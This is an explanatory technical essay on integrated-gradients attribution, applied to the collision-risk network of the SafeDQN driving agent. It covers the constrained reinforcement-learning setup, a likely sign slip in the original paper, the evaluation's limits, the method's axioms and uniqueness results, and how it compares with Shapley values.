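# Integrated gradients for explaining a learned risk estimate: attribution to input features and to other agents

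## What a learned risk estimate is, and what there is to explain

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining one output of a neural network by dividing it among the numbers the network received. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and tried it on networks for images, text and chemistry. An attribution is a list of signed numbers, one for each entry of the input, showing how much that entry raised or lowered the output relative to a baseline. The baseline is a second input that represents the absence of whatever may have caused the output. For an image network, the paper suggests an all-black picture. For a list of traffic measurements, the obvious counterpart is a list of zeros, although a zero may not mean absence there.

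*How to Learn from Risk* (2022), by Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues, presents SafeDQN, an agent that drives a simulated car through traffic and uses a separate network to estimate collision risk. The researchers applied integrated gradients to that network to find out which of the surrounding cars its estimate depended on. What we can learn from the result depends on what quantity the network estimates and how good the estimate is.

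### A decision problem with a constraint

SafeDQN learns by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation (the state, s), picks an action a, and receives a number, the reward r. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for picking actions, with the highest expected sum of future rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. SafeDQN sets the discount factor γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The reward at each step is the car's speed as a fraction of its maximum speed, plus 100 for reaching the goal or minus 100 for a crash or a wrong turn.

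Safety enters through a second signal, the cost c, which is 1 at the step where the agent crashes and 0 at every other step. A constrained Markov decision process is a decision problem with both signals and a threshold ϑ. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor give the usual form in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), here with SafeDQN's symbol for the threshold:

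maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ ϑ

J_R(π) is the expected discounted reward under the policy π, averaged over starting situations, and J_C(π) is the expected cost, averaged in the same way.

Schmidt and colleagues state a stricter constraint, in which the expected cost must stay under the threshold for every state and every action. No policy can satisfy it, because they set the threshold at 0.001, and an action that drives straight into the next car costs 1 whatever the agent does afterwards. Their training procedure compares the average crash cost per episode with the threshold, so in effect it trains the agent toward the averaged form of the constraint.

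### Two networks and a weight between them

The simplest way to make an agent respect a cost is to subtract it from the reward with a fixed weight, r − λc. Choosing λ is hard because the agent crashes if λ is too small and hardly moves if λ is too large. Tessler and colleagues let the training procedure adjust λ, raising it as long as the agent breaks the constraint. SafeDQN uses the same idea, but it builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), which stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it many times. If the stored rewards were computed with an old λ, they are outdated as soon as λ changes. Storing reward and cost separately fixes this, but a single network trained on the weighted sum is still wrong each time λ changes.

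Hence the two networks. One, Q, estimates utility, the discounted reward still to come. The other, Q_C, estimates risk, the discounted cost still to come. The weight λ touches neither of them during training and comes in only when the agent chooses an action. Each network has two layers of 256 units, and training moves its output towards a target:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

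target for Q_C(s, a) = c + γ · min over a′ of Q_C(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and a′ ranges over the actions available there. The utility target assumes that the agent then takes the most rewarding action, and the risk target assumes that it takes the least costly one. In practice, each target adds up eight recorded steps of reward or cost before applying the maximum or minimum.

The weight follows its own rule, every 2,000 steps:

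new λ = λ + α · (average crash cost of the last N episodes − ϑ)

λ starts at 100 and is updated with a learning rate α of 1. Training lasts 2 million steps, which makes 1,000 updates. If the agent never crashes, λ falls by 0.001 at each update, or 1 in total. If it crashes in a tenth of its episodes, λ rises by 99 in total. The rule could therefore correct a starting value that was too low, but it had no practical way to correct one that was too high.

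The formula that joins the two estimates contains what must be a slip. Schmidt and colleagues print, as their equation 6,

Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) + λ · Q_C(s, a)

and the agent takes the action with the highest Q̂. Their overview figure has the same plus sign. But crashes cost +1, and the risk network's own target takes a minimum over actions, so a high Q_C is bad. Suppose braking has a utility of 50 and a risk of 0.01, overtaking a utility of 52 and a risk of 0.10, and λ is 100. With the plus sign braking scores 51 and overtaking 62, and the agent picks the riskier action because it is riskier. With a minus sign the scores are 49 and 42. Recording costs as negative numbers would not rescue the printed version, since the minimum in the risk target would then select the most dangerous continuation. The authors' own formula for the fixed weight has a minus, as do the corresponding formulas of Tessler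 and colleagues, of Wu, Tang and colleagues in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and of *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The formula to read is Q − λQ_C.

The two networks are also less separate than their names suggest. A crash counts as 1 in the risk signal, which, with λ at 100, takes 100 points off the score of an action that collides immediately. The crash also brings a reward of −100, which goes into Q. This penalty was kept so that agents without a risk network would also have a reason to avoid collisions. As a result, about half of SafeDQN's aversion to an immediate crash is in the utility network, which an explanation of Q_C does not cover.

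### What goes into the risk network and what comes out

Both networks receive the same observation vector. Every entry has a known physical meaning, which was chosen for transparency. This also makes attributions easier to read, since a share assigned to "distance of the car ahead" is easier to judge than a share assigned to one pixel. The car that the agent drives is called the ego car.

| Part of the vector | Entries | Meaning |
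|---|---|---|
| Ego car | x, y, v, θ, v_target | position (two coordinates), speed, yaw angle, and the speed it is to reach |
| Each other car within a set radius | x′, y′, v′, φ, d | position, speed and rotation angle relative to the ego car, and distance from it |
| Each waypoint of the current lane | x′, y′, φ, d | the same quantities without a speed |
| Lane options | one entry per option, 0 or 1 | which lane changes are open |

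Scaling puts each entry of the vector between −1 and 1. The distance d adds no information, since x′ and y′ already determine it. The five numbers for another car don't include its acceleration or any sign of where its driver means to go. Some hazards are also missing from the simulated world. The group's related simulation environment, described in *Driver Dojo* (Rietsch, Huang and colleagues, 2022), lacks pedestrians and obstacles that block the view, among other things, and all its traffic consists of passenger cars.

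The agent has eight actions: do nothing, switch to the left lane, switch to the right lane, or set one of five evenly spaced target speeds from 0 to 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h). The simulation moves the car along its lane by interpolating between waypoints at the current speed, so the agent does not control the steering wheel or pedals.

For any one situation, the risk network returns eight numbers, one per action. Integrated gradients explains a single number, so Schmidt and colleagues summed the eight for their pictures. They noted that an expert could also examine each action separately.

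### What the number means

A crash ends the episode, so the agent incurs the cost at most once. The discounted cost of a drive is then γ^T if a crash comes T steps from now, and 0 if none comes. Q_C is meant to be the average of that quantity. It can be read as a probability only for an immediate crash, because discounting gives later crashes less weight. With γ = 0.99, a collision that is certain to happen in 50 steps has a discounted cost of 0.99^50, or about 0.61, which is almost the same as for a 60% chance of colliding at once.

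An average also assumes some way of driving after the first action. Because the risk target takes a minimum, it assumes the safest way available. The paper describes Q_C as the expected cost of taking an action "and then following a risk-optimal policy". The deployed agent instead maximises Q − λQ_C, so it will accept some risk for speed. Suppose there is a queue of stopped cars some way ahead and the action is "set the target speed to 14". If the car could still brake in time at the next step, a perfect Q_C would be close to zero, whether or not the agent is going to brake. This is less serious than it sounds, because the agent recomputes the estimate at every step and the value rises as the options run out. Still, a low value means only that a way out remains, and the agent may not take it. Even a perfect Q_C would be only a lower bound on the discounted collision cost of the agent's own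 driving.

Other designs avoid the gap. Constrained DQN, which Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues proposed in *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020), predicts the undiscounted cost over a fixed number of steps under the agent's current policy. This prediction is easier to interpret because it is the expected cost within, say, ten seconds. Schmidt and colleagues rejected the fixed horizon because an action can lead to a collision long afterwards. They also tried a variant of SafeDQN in which both networks assume that the agent continues with the action that is best on the combined score, so Q_C refers to the deployed policy. This variant had no crashes in four of the six test scenarios. Its crash rate was 1% in the fifth and 38% in the last, where the standard version's was 18%.

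Training makes the estimate differ from its definition in two further ways. The eight-step targets include costs from the actions the agent took when it collected the data, some of them random, so the first eight steps of the predicted future are not the safest driving either. This raises the estimate. Taking the minimum over actions lowers it, because the smallest of several noisy estimates tends to be one with a negative error. For example, if eight actions all have a true risk of 0.10 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the smallest estimate averages about 0.03. This error then carries over into the next target.

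Gao, Ding and colleagues examined this effect in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025), for an update of the same form as SafeDQN's. They compared the cost estimates of two other safe-learning algorithms with the average cost over 1,000 simulated episodes and found the estimates too low throughout training in multiple environments. Wu and colleagues found severe underestimation in an algorithm that, like SafeDQN, learns from stored experience. To counter this, they train several cost networks and use the mean plus a multiple of the spread between them. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses a similar method. None of this work tested SafeDQN, but SafeDQN has both the minimum and the replay buffer, and its paper describes no correction for the bias in Q_C, so anyone who takes its low values at face value needs to show that they are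 accurate.

### How well the agent and its estimator did

SafeDQN was tested in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, on six scenarios: a left turn, a right turn, a roundabout, and merging onto, driving along and leaving a highway. The traffic was heavily randomised; for example, a random car ahead of the agent braked hard every three seconds. SafeDQN was compared with DQN and PPO (a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly), both with a fixed penalty for crashes, and with RCPO+, a version of Tessler and colleagues' method that has separate estimators for reward and cost. Each algorithm was trained four times on each scenario.

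| Scenario | DQN crashes | PPO crashes | RCPO+ crashes | SafeDQN crashes | Q_C recall | Q_C precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0% | 8% | 4% | 0% | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Right turn | 30% | 10% | 4% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Roundabout | 4% | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Highway-Merge | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Highway-Drive | 20% | 20% | 16% | 18% | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Highway-Split | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0.81 | 0.97 |

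SafeDQN's crash rates of zero are impressive but need some care. Schmidt and colleagues claim much safer driving than all baselines on five of the six scenarios, but on three of those five, at least one baseline also has a crash rate of zero. From each training run, they kept only the tenth of evaluations with the lowest crash rates and reported the one with the highest return. Each evaluation covered 100 episodes, and four runs of 100 are too few to check a threshold of one crash in a thousand. RCPO+ also trained with a laxer threshold, 0.01 rather than 0.001. Safety sometimes came with a much lower return. On the roundabout, SafeDQN's return was 44 against PPO's 118, and on Highway-Merge it was 5 against 45.

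The last two columns, recall and precision, matter more for explaining Q_C because they measure the risk network, while a crash rate measures the whole agent. An estimate is high if Q_C exceeds a chosen threshold t. Recall is the share of crashing actions that had a high estimate, and precision is the share of actions with a high estimate that crashed. On the left turn, recall was 96% and precision was 97%. On Highway-Drive, recall was still 86%, but precision was only about 20%.

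These numbers test only a small part of what Q_C is supposed to estimate. An action counts as crashing only if the collision follows within the same time step, so the correct answer is 1 and the network doesn't have to predict later steps. Correct early warnings can count as false alarms. Ten steps before an unavoidable collision, the right value is about 0.90, which lowers the precision score if the threshold t is below that. The precision of 0.21 on Highway-Drive could therefore come from an overcautious network, which is how the paper interprets low precision in general, or partly from correct early warnings. The excellent precision elsewhere is also ambiguous. If 98% of the high estimates fall on the step of the collision, hardly any fall on the steps before it. Either t was close to 1, or the network recognised collisions only at the last moment. The paper does not give t, so we can't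 tell which.

The samples are a second weakness because they came from the replay buffer, the data on which the network trained. They therefore don't show how accurate the estimates are in unfamiliar traffic or on another road layout. In *Driver Dojo*, where the road layouts also vary, Rietsch and colleagues trained ordinary DQN agents on 100 configurations. These agents crashed in 31% of episodes on unseen roundabouts, compared with 4% for DQN on SafeDQN's single roundabout. Rewards and training differ between the two experiments, so the gap is only suggestive.

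Schmidt and colleagues justify their simple metrics by noting that the true value of Q_C cannot be sampled during training, because the optimal policy is unknown. After training, however, one can check an estimate by starting from the given situation, taking the action, letting the car follow the lowest Q_C from then on, and averaging the discounted cost over many simulated drives. If the estimate is well below that average, it may depend on an escape that the car does not find even when it follows the lowest Q_C. Gao and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for the policies they studied, as did Wu and colleagues.

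### The estimate and the danger

An attribution explains the trained network's estimate, whether or not that estimate is accurate. Suppose a car is about to cut in from the right and the true risk of the current action is 0.40, but the network returns 0.02 because its training data contained nothing similar. Integrated gradients will divide the difference between 0.02 and the network's output at the baseline among the inputs. The car on the right may receive almost none of it, which would be a correct account of the estimate but a badly wrong account of the road. The same holds for false alarms. On Highway-Drive, most high estimates preceded no immediate collision, but each still has an attribution that divides it among the surrounding cars, just as in a real emergency.

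Many of the agents reportedly based the risk estimate on cars that were close by and might cross the agent's path. This is somewhat reassuring evidence about which inputs Q_C relies on, but a network can rely on the right cars and still get the size of the risk wrong. A plainly dangerous car with an attribution share near zero would be hard to interpret, because the network could have overlooked the car, or the attribution method may have misdescribed a network that did take it into account. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could separate a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, so they set out to justify integrated gradients by axioms instead.

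## How integrated gradients divides a prediction among its inputs

The simplest way to divide a network's output among its inputs is to multiply each entry of the input by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that entry changes and the others stay fixed. This is exact for a linear model. If a risk score is 0.5 × speed + 0.2 × proximity, the gradients are the coefficients 0.5 and 0.2, and the two products add up to the score. A neural network has no fixed coefficients, but using the gradient at the given input in their place gives a first attempt at an attribution.

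Sundararajan and colleagues show how this attempt fails, using a network with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. So f rises with slope 1 from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input attributes nothing to x, even though x is the only input and the output has risen from 0 to 1.

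Collision estimates are prone to this failure. The discounted cost of a drive cannot exceed 1, so a good estimate must level off as a crash becomes certain. If the agent can no longer avoid a car two metres ahead, a car one metre ahead would be no worse. The gradient with respect to the distance is then close to 0, and an explanation based on it would make the distance seem unimportant.

### The formula

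Integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole way from the baseline to the input, instead of taking it only at the end:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the output to explain, for example Q_C for one action. The observation vector is x, the baseline is x′, and i is the entry whose share we want. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The fraction after the integral sign is the slope of F in entry i at that point. Because α covers an interval of length 1, the integral is the average slope along that line. The factor in front is the difference between entry i and its baseline value.

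So each share is a distance times an average slope. In the one-input network, the slope is 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2. The average slope is 0.5, so the input's share is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

The gradient's units differ between entries, such as risk per metre for a position and risk per metre-per-second for a speed. Multiplying each entry's gradient by the entry's difference from its baseline value cancels the entry's unit, so every share is an amount of risk and we can compare the shares of a position and a speed. An entry that equals its baseline value always has a share of 0, however important it is, which matters when choosing a baseline.

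### Why the shares add up

Completeness, the property that the shares sum to F(x) − F(x′), takes three steps to prove. First, follow the output along the line by defining g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), so that g(0) is the output at the baseline and g(1) the output at the input. Next, apply the chain rule. All entries move at once, entry i at the constant speed x_i − x′_i, so the output changes at the rate

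g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i

with each slope taken at the current point on the line. Finally, the fundamental theorem of calculus says that a function's total change is the integral of its rate of change:

F(x) − F(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = Σ_i IG_i(x)

The last step exchanges the sum and the integral, after which each term is the formula for one share.

The shares sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. If Q_C is 0.30 at the input and 0.10 at the baseline, the shares sum to 0.20. If Q_C is instead 0.50 at the baseline, they sum to −0.20, even though the situation carries real risk.

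Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for any network that is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that this condition is too weak. Cantor's staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 at almost every point, so averaging the slope gives a total change of 0 instead of 1. The path can also run along a kink, where the partial derivatives do not exist. This happens for max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), because the two entries are equal at every point of the line. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness when F is Lipschitz continuous, which limits how fast it can change, and differentiable at almost every point of the path itself.

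Integrated gradients requires the gradient to exist at almost every point along the path. This condition rarely matters for a trained network, because ReLU networks are Lipschitz continuous and a path is unlikely to run exactly along a kink. When one does, software still returns attributions, but they can depend on how the function is written. For example, max(x₁, x₂) equals both ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. Along a path where x₁ = x₂, with the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0, the first version gives all the credit to x₂ and the second gives it all to x₁.

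### A worked example

Suppose the risk estimate were proximity times closing speed, F(p, v) = p × v, with both inputs scaled between 0 and 1. In the situation being explained, p = 0.8 and v = 0.5, so the output is 0.4. If the baseline sets both inputs to 0, its output is 0, so the two inputs' shares must sum to 0.4.

The slope of F in p is v, and the slope in v is p. On the line from the baseline, p = 0.8α and v = 0.5α, which gives:

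| Entry | Slope at α | Average slope | Distance moved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 0.5α | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Closing speed | 0.8α | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Using only the gradient at the input would have attributed 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to proximity and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to closing speed. These sum to 0.8, which is twice the output.

The two shares are equal even though 0.8 is larger than 0.5, because integrated gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, whatever the values of the inputs (measured from the baseline). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) derives this general rule. In p × v each exponent is 1, so the split is even. If risk were p × v², closing speed would receive two thirds.

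Lerma and Lucas illustrate the attribution for products of this kind with a graph that has proximity on the horizontal axis and closing speed on the vertical axis. Inside a rectangle 0.8 wide and 0.5 high, the area under the path is proximity's share and the area above it is closing speed's share. The straight path is the rectangle's diagonal, which divides the area of 0.4 in half. A path that raises proximity to 0.8 before raising closing speed follows the bottom and right sides of the rectangle. It has no area under it, so closing speed receives all 0.4. Completeness holds for both paths, so it can't determine which one to use.

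### Computing the shares

Outside toy examples, software replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues use

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ_k ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i

where k runs from 1 to m. The computer takes m equally spaced points on the line, computes the gradient at each and averages. One gradient computation provides the slopes for all entries at once, so the cost depends on m and hardly at all on the number of entries.

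For the product, m = 10 places the points at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Their average is 0.55, where the exact average is 0.5, so both shares come out 10% too high:

| Rule | m | Proximity | Closing speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum from the paper | 10 | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.440 |
| Sum from the paper | 20 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.420 |
| Sum from the paper | 100 | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.404 |
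| Midpoints | any | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |

The paper's sum overshoots because it uses the slope at the far end of each interval, where this function's slope is largest. The midpoint rule uses the slope in the middle of each interval (α = 0.05, 0.15 and so on for m = 10), and it is exact here because the slope increases linearly. On other smooth functions it is not exact, but usually much closer than the paper's sum for the same m. Much of that advantage disappears at a ReLU kink, where the slope jumps.

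Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. They recommend using completeness to check the approximation, by comparing the sum of the shares with F(x) − F(x′) and increasing m if the two disagree. For a translation network, which they describe as highly nonlinear, they needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

Risk estimates may need many steps too. For example, an estimate might stay at 0 until 61% of the way from the baseline to the input, rise linearly to 1 by 62%, and stay there. With 20 midpoints, the nearest ones to the rise are at 57.5% and 62.5%, so every measured slope is 0 and so is every share. The completeness check reveals the error because the shares sum to 0 while the output changed by 1. With 100 midpoints, one falls within the rise, where the output increases at a rate of 100 per unit of α, and the shares correctly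 sum to 1. Crash costs can change this sharply because an episode either ends in a crash or does not.

The check can also pass when the shares are wrong. For F = x₁ + x₁(x₁ − x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the exact shares are 1.5 and −0.5. The paper's sum gives 1.55 and −0.55 with m = 10, and 2 and −1 with m = 1. The total is 1 every time because the errors in the two slopes cancel. It is safer to double m as well and see whether the individual shares change.

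### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the method from axioms, which are properties that any sensible attribution should have. They introduce sensitivity and implementation invariance first and then add the others.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one entry only, and the outputs differ, that entry has a nonzero share. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that return the same output for every possible input have the same attributions. |
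| Dummy | An entry that never affects the output has a share of 0. |
| Linearity | The attributions of a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their attributions. |
| Completeness | The shares add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. |
| Symmetry | If swapping two entries never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their shares are equal. |

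Most of these follow from the formula. If an entry never affects the output, its slope is 0 everywhere and so is its average. The slope of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes, so the shares combine in the same way. Sensitivity also depends on completeness. The factor in front gives 0 to every entry that has not moved, so the single entry that has moved must receive the whole difference. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that completeness alone would not be enough, since another method's shares could have the right total and still give 0 to that entry.

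The plain gradient fails sensitivity, as the one-input network showed. Implementation invariance rules out two other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Both work backwards through the network layer by layer, comparing values at the input with values at a reference point instead of using slopes. Sundararajan and colleagues test them on a pair of networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

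g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner parts differ when x₁ is below 1, but the outer ReLU then returns 0 for both networks, so f and g always have the same output. At the input (3, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for either network. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation each assign different values for f than for g. Training can produce either network by chance, and an explanation of what the network computes should not depend on which one it produced.

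SafeDQN ranks actions by Q − λQ_C. Because integrated gradients is linear, the attribution of this score for a given λ is the attribution of Q minus λ times the attribution of Q_C, with the same baseline for both. An analyst can therefore compute the two separately to see how much of a car's influence on the decision comes through predicted risk and how much through predicted reward. Linearity also means that attributing the sum of the eight risk outputs, as Schmidt and colleagues did, gives the same result as attributing each output separately and adding the results.

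### From cost sharing to a claim of uniqueness

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline uses the same formula as a cost-sharing method from economics that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Their method splits the cost of a joint project, such as a water system that several towns build together, when the total cost is a function of everyone's demand. It lets all demands grow in proportion from zero to their actual size and charges each participant for the extra cost that its own growing demand causes along the way. In integrated gradients, the entries of the input replace the demands, and the model's output replaces the total cost.

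Sundararajan and colleagues used this link to argue for choosing integrated gradients over other acceptable methods. A path method adds up slopes along some path, straight or not, from the baseline to the input. They first claim that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together. For this they cite a theorem that Eric Friedman proved for cost sharing in 2004. They then claim that the straight line is the only path that satisfies symmetry.

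Neither part is true as stated. Lundstrom and colleagues found that Friedman's theorem assumes a cost that never falls when demand rises, and shares that are never negative. These assumptions make sense for towns sharing the cost of water but fail for a risk network, where a greater distance should lower the estimate and so have a negative share. The paths in Friedman's theorem are also monotone, which means that no entry reverses direction between the baseline and the input. If negative shares are allowed, attributions computed along paths that reverse direction also satisfy the four axioms.

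The results can be strange, as the product of proximity and closing speed shows. A path can start at (0, 0), go once around the rectangle (right along the bottom, up, back along the top, down to the start), and then go right and up to (0.8, 0.5). Adding up the slopes along this path gives proximity a share of −0.4 and closing speed a share of 0.8, even though more proximity never lowers the risk in this function. The shares still add up to the correct total of 0.4, and the other three axioms also hold.

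Lundstrom and colleagues rule out such cases by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no share may be negative if moving entries from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. They use it to correct the first claim, proving that the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity are exactly the averages over monotone paths. For networks with kinks, the result needs conditions like those for completeness.

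Lerma and Lucas found the flaw in the second claim. Symmetry applies only when two entries have equal values in both the input and the baseline. A method can follow the straight line in those cases and any curve it likes in all others. They call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line, but it is enough to refute the claim. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a similar one, in which entry i moves as

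x′_i + (x_i − x′_i) × t^((x_i − x′_i)²)

while t goes from 0 to 1. On the product at (0.8, 0.5), the shares become 0.29 for proximity and 0.11 for closing speed. This method satisfies all six axioms in the table, and so does integrated gradients with its 0.2 and 0.2.

Another axiom from cost sharing, affine scale invariance, excludes the curve. It requires the attributions to stay the same when an entry's unit or zero point changes, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, provided the baseline and the network's formula change with it. The curve violates this axiom. If we measure closing speed in a unit half as large, 0.5 becomes 1.0, and the shares change from 0.29 and 0.11 to 0.16 and 0.24. The straight line satisfies the axiom because it stays straight under any such change.

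### The repaired results

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn collected the corrected theorems and added new ones. Each row of the table gives a set of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

| Methods considered | Axioms |
|---|---|
| Monotone paths, one for each pair of input and baseline | symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All baseline methods | linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
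| All baseline methods | linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity (and non-decreasing positivity if the network has ReLU or max units) |
| All baseline methods, for analytic functions | division of products by exponents, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Proportionality requires each share to be proportional to its entry when the output depends only on the sum of the entries and the baseline is zero. Symmetric monotonicity compares two entries, possibly in two different networks. If the output is at least as steep in the second entry as in the first throughout the region between baseline and input, the second entry's share per unit of distance moved must be at least as large as the first's. The last row extends the rule for products to all analytic functions, which are functions that their Taylor polynomials approximate arbitrarily well.

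Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) claimed an earlier version of the second row's result in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*: linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, proportionality and symmetry uniquely determine integrated gradients. To prove this, they split a network's function into the difference of two increasing functions and treated each as a cost-sharing problem. Lundstrom and colleagues objected that the axioms did not guarantee non-negative shares for the two functions, so the cost-sharing theorem did not apply. Adding non-decreasing positivity as an axiom fills this gap as well.

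There are now proper uniqueness theorems, but each is only as convincing as its least obvious axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more sensible for cost sharing than for machine learning. It is fair to pay investors in a fund in proportion to their stakes, but a model's inputs may be a distance and a speed, whose sum has no physical meaning.

Affine scale invariance is easier to accept, since an explanation shouldn't depend on whether distances are in metres or feet. But it covers only changes of unit and zero point. Suppose the product network received u, the square of the closing speed, and took the root internally, so that F = p × √u. In the same situation, u = 0.25 and the risk is still 0.4. The exponent rule now gives proximity two thirds of the risk, or 0.27, and speed 0.13. How designers encode a measurement therefore affects the attribution, even when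 two encodings carry the same information.

### The Shapley value

The best-known alternative that satisfies the six axioms comes from a paper by Lloyd Shapley from 1953 and averages over many paths. Start at the baseline and switch the entries to their input values one at a time, in some order. Each time, record how much the output changes. The Shapley value of an entry is its average change over all possible orders. As a formula,

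φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S and i) − v(S) )

where S ranges over all groups of entries without i, |S| is the size of the group, n is the number of entries, and v(S) is the network's output when the entries in S have their input values and all others their baseline values. The factor in square brackets is the probability that exactly the entries in S come before i in a random order. Sundararajan and Najmi call this version Baseline Shapley, to distinguish it from versions that fill in the missing entries from data and can give very different results.

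On p × v, the Shapley value gives the same attributions as integrated gradients. The entry added second receives 0.4 and the first receives 0, so each averages 0.2 over the two orders. On p × v², the two methods differ because the Shapley value still gives half to each entry.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line x₂ is always three times as large as x₁, so the minimum is always x₁. Its slope is 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂, and integrated gradients gives the whole change to x₁. For the Shapley value there are two orders. If x₁ goes first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ follows, and x₂ receives 1. If x₂ goes first, x₁ receives 1. The average is one half each. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for the same function at (5, 1), but their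 own definition gives one half each there too.)

Each answer fits a different question. If we ask which entry limits the output, the answer is x₁, since changing x₂ slightly from 3 has no effect. If we ask which entries are necessary for a nonzero output, both are equally necessary, because setting either to 0 makes the minimum 0. Integrated gradients therefore gives x₂ a share of zero even though removing it would reduce the output to 0. In a risk estimate, x₂ could be a condition without which there would be no danger. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

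The two methods are still closely related. Sundararajan and Najmi split each entry's change into many small steps, treat every step as a separate player, and compute the Shapley value over random orders of all the steps. With enough steps, the entries have completed nearly the same fraction of their changes at any point in a random order, so the path stays close to the straight line. For smooth functions, the result approaches integrated gradients. In the minimum example, x₂ is then larger than x₁ along nearly the whole path, so almost every increase in the minimum comes from a step of x₁.

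Integrated gradients takes less computation than an exact Shapley value, which requires the network's output for every group of entries. Ten other cars in range of SafeDQN's agent contribute 50 entries, which form about 10^15 groups. Sampling orders at random gives an approximation with much less computation. The Shapley value also requires the network's output on mixtures of input and baseline, where Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that networks behave oddly. In SafeDQN's case, a mixture might pair a car's true position with a distance of zero. However, integrated gradients needs gradients, so it can't explain models such as ensembles of decision trees.

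### What the axioms leave open

The axioms determine what the shares must add up to, when a share must be 0 and how shares combine, but they don't ensure that the shares answer a reader's questions. For example, someone reviewing a risk estimate may want to know what the network would have returned if the car on the right had been slower or absent, which the shares are not designed to show. A later section gives a theorem on what the shares don't show about small changes.

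Part of the difficulty is that each share belongs to a single entry, so the list of shares cannot show that a risk comes from a combination of entries. In the product example, removing either proximity or closing speed would reduce the risk to zero, although their shares of 0.2 each suggest that 0.2 would remain. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic that the network uses.

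Implementation invariance is also weaker than its name suggests, because it applies only to networks that agree on every possible input, including inputs that cannot occur. For example, SafeDQN's observation vector includes a redundant distance d, so one network could compute 1 − d and another 1 − √(x′² + y′²). They would return the same estimate in every real traffic situation, but not for impossible vectors in which d contradicts the position. For a car at x′ = 0.3, y′ = 0.4 and d = 0.5, with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives −0.5 to the distance in the first network and nothing to the position. In the second it gives −0.18 to x′, −0.32 to y′ and nothing to the distance. The axioms permit this, and both attributions describe their networks correctly. Both networks take distance into account, but the second computes it from the position instead of using d.

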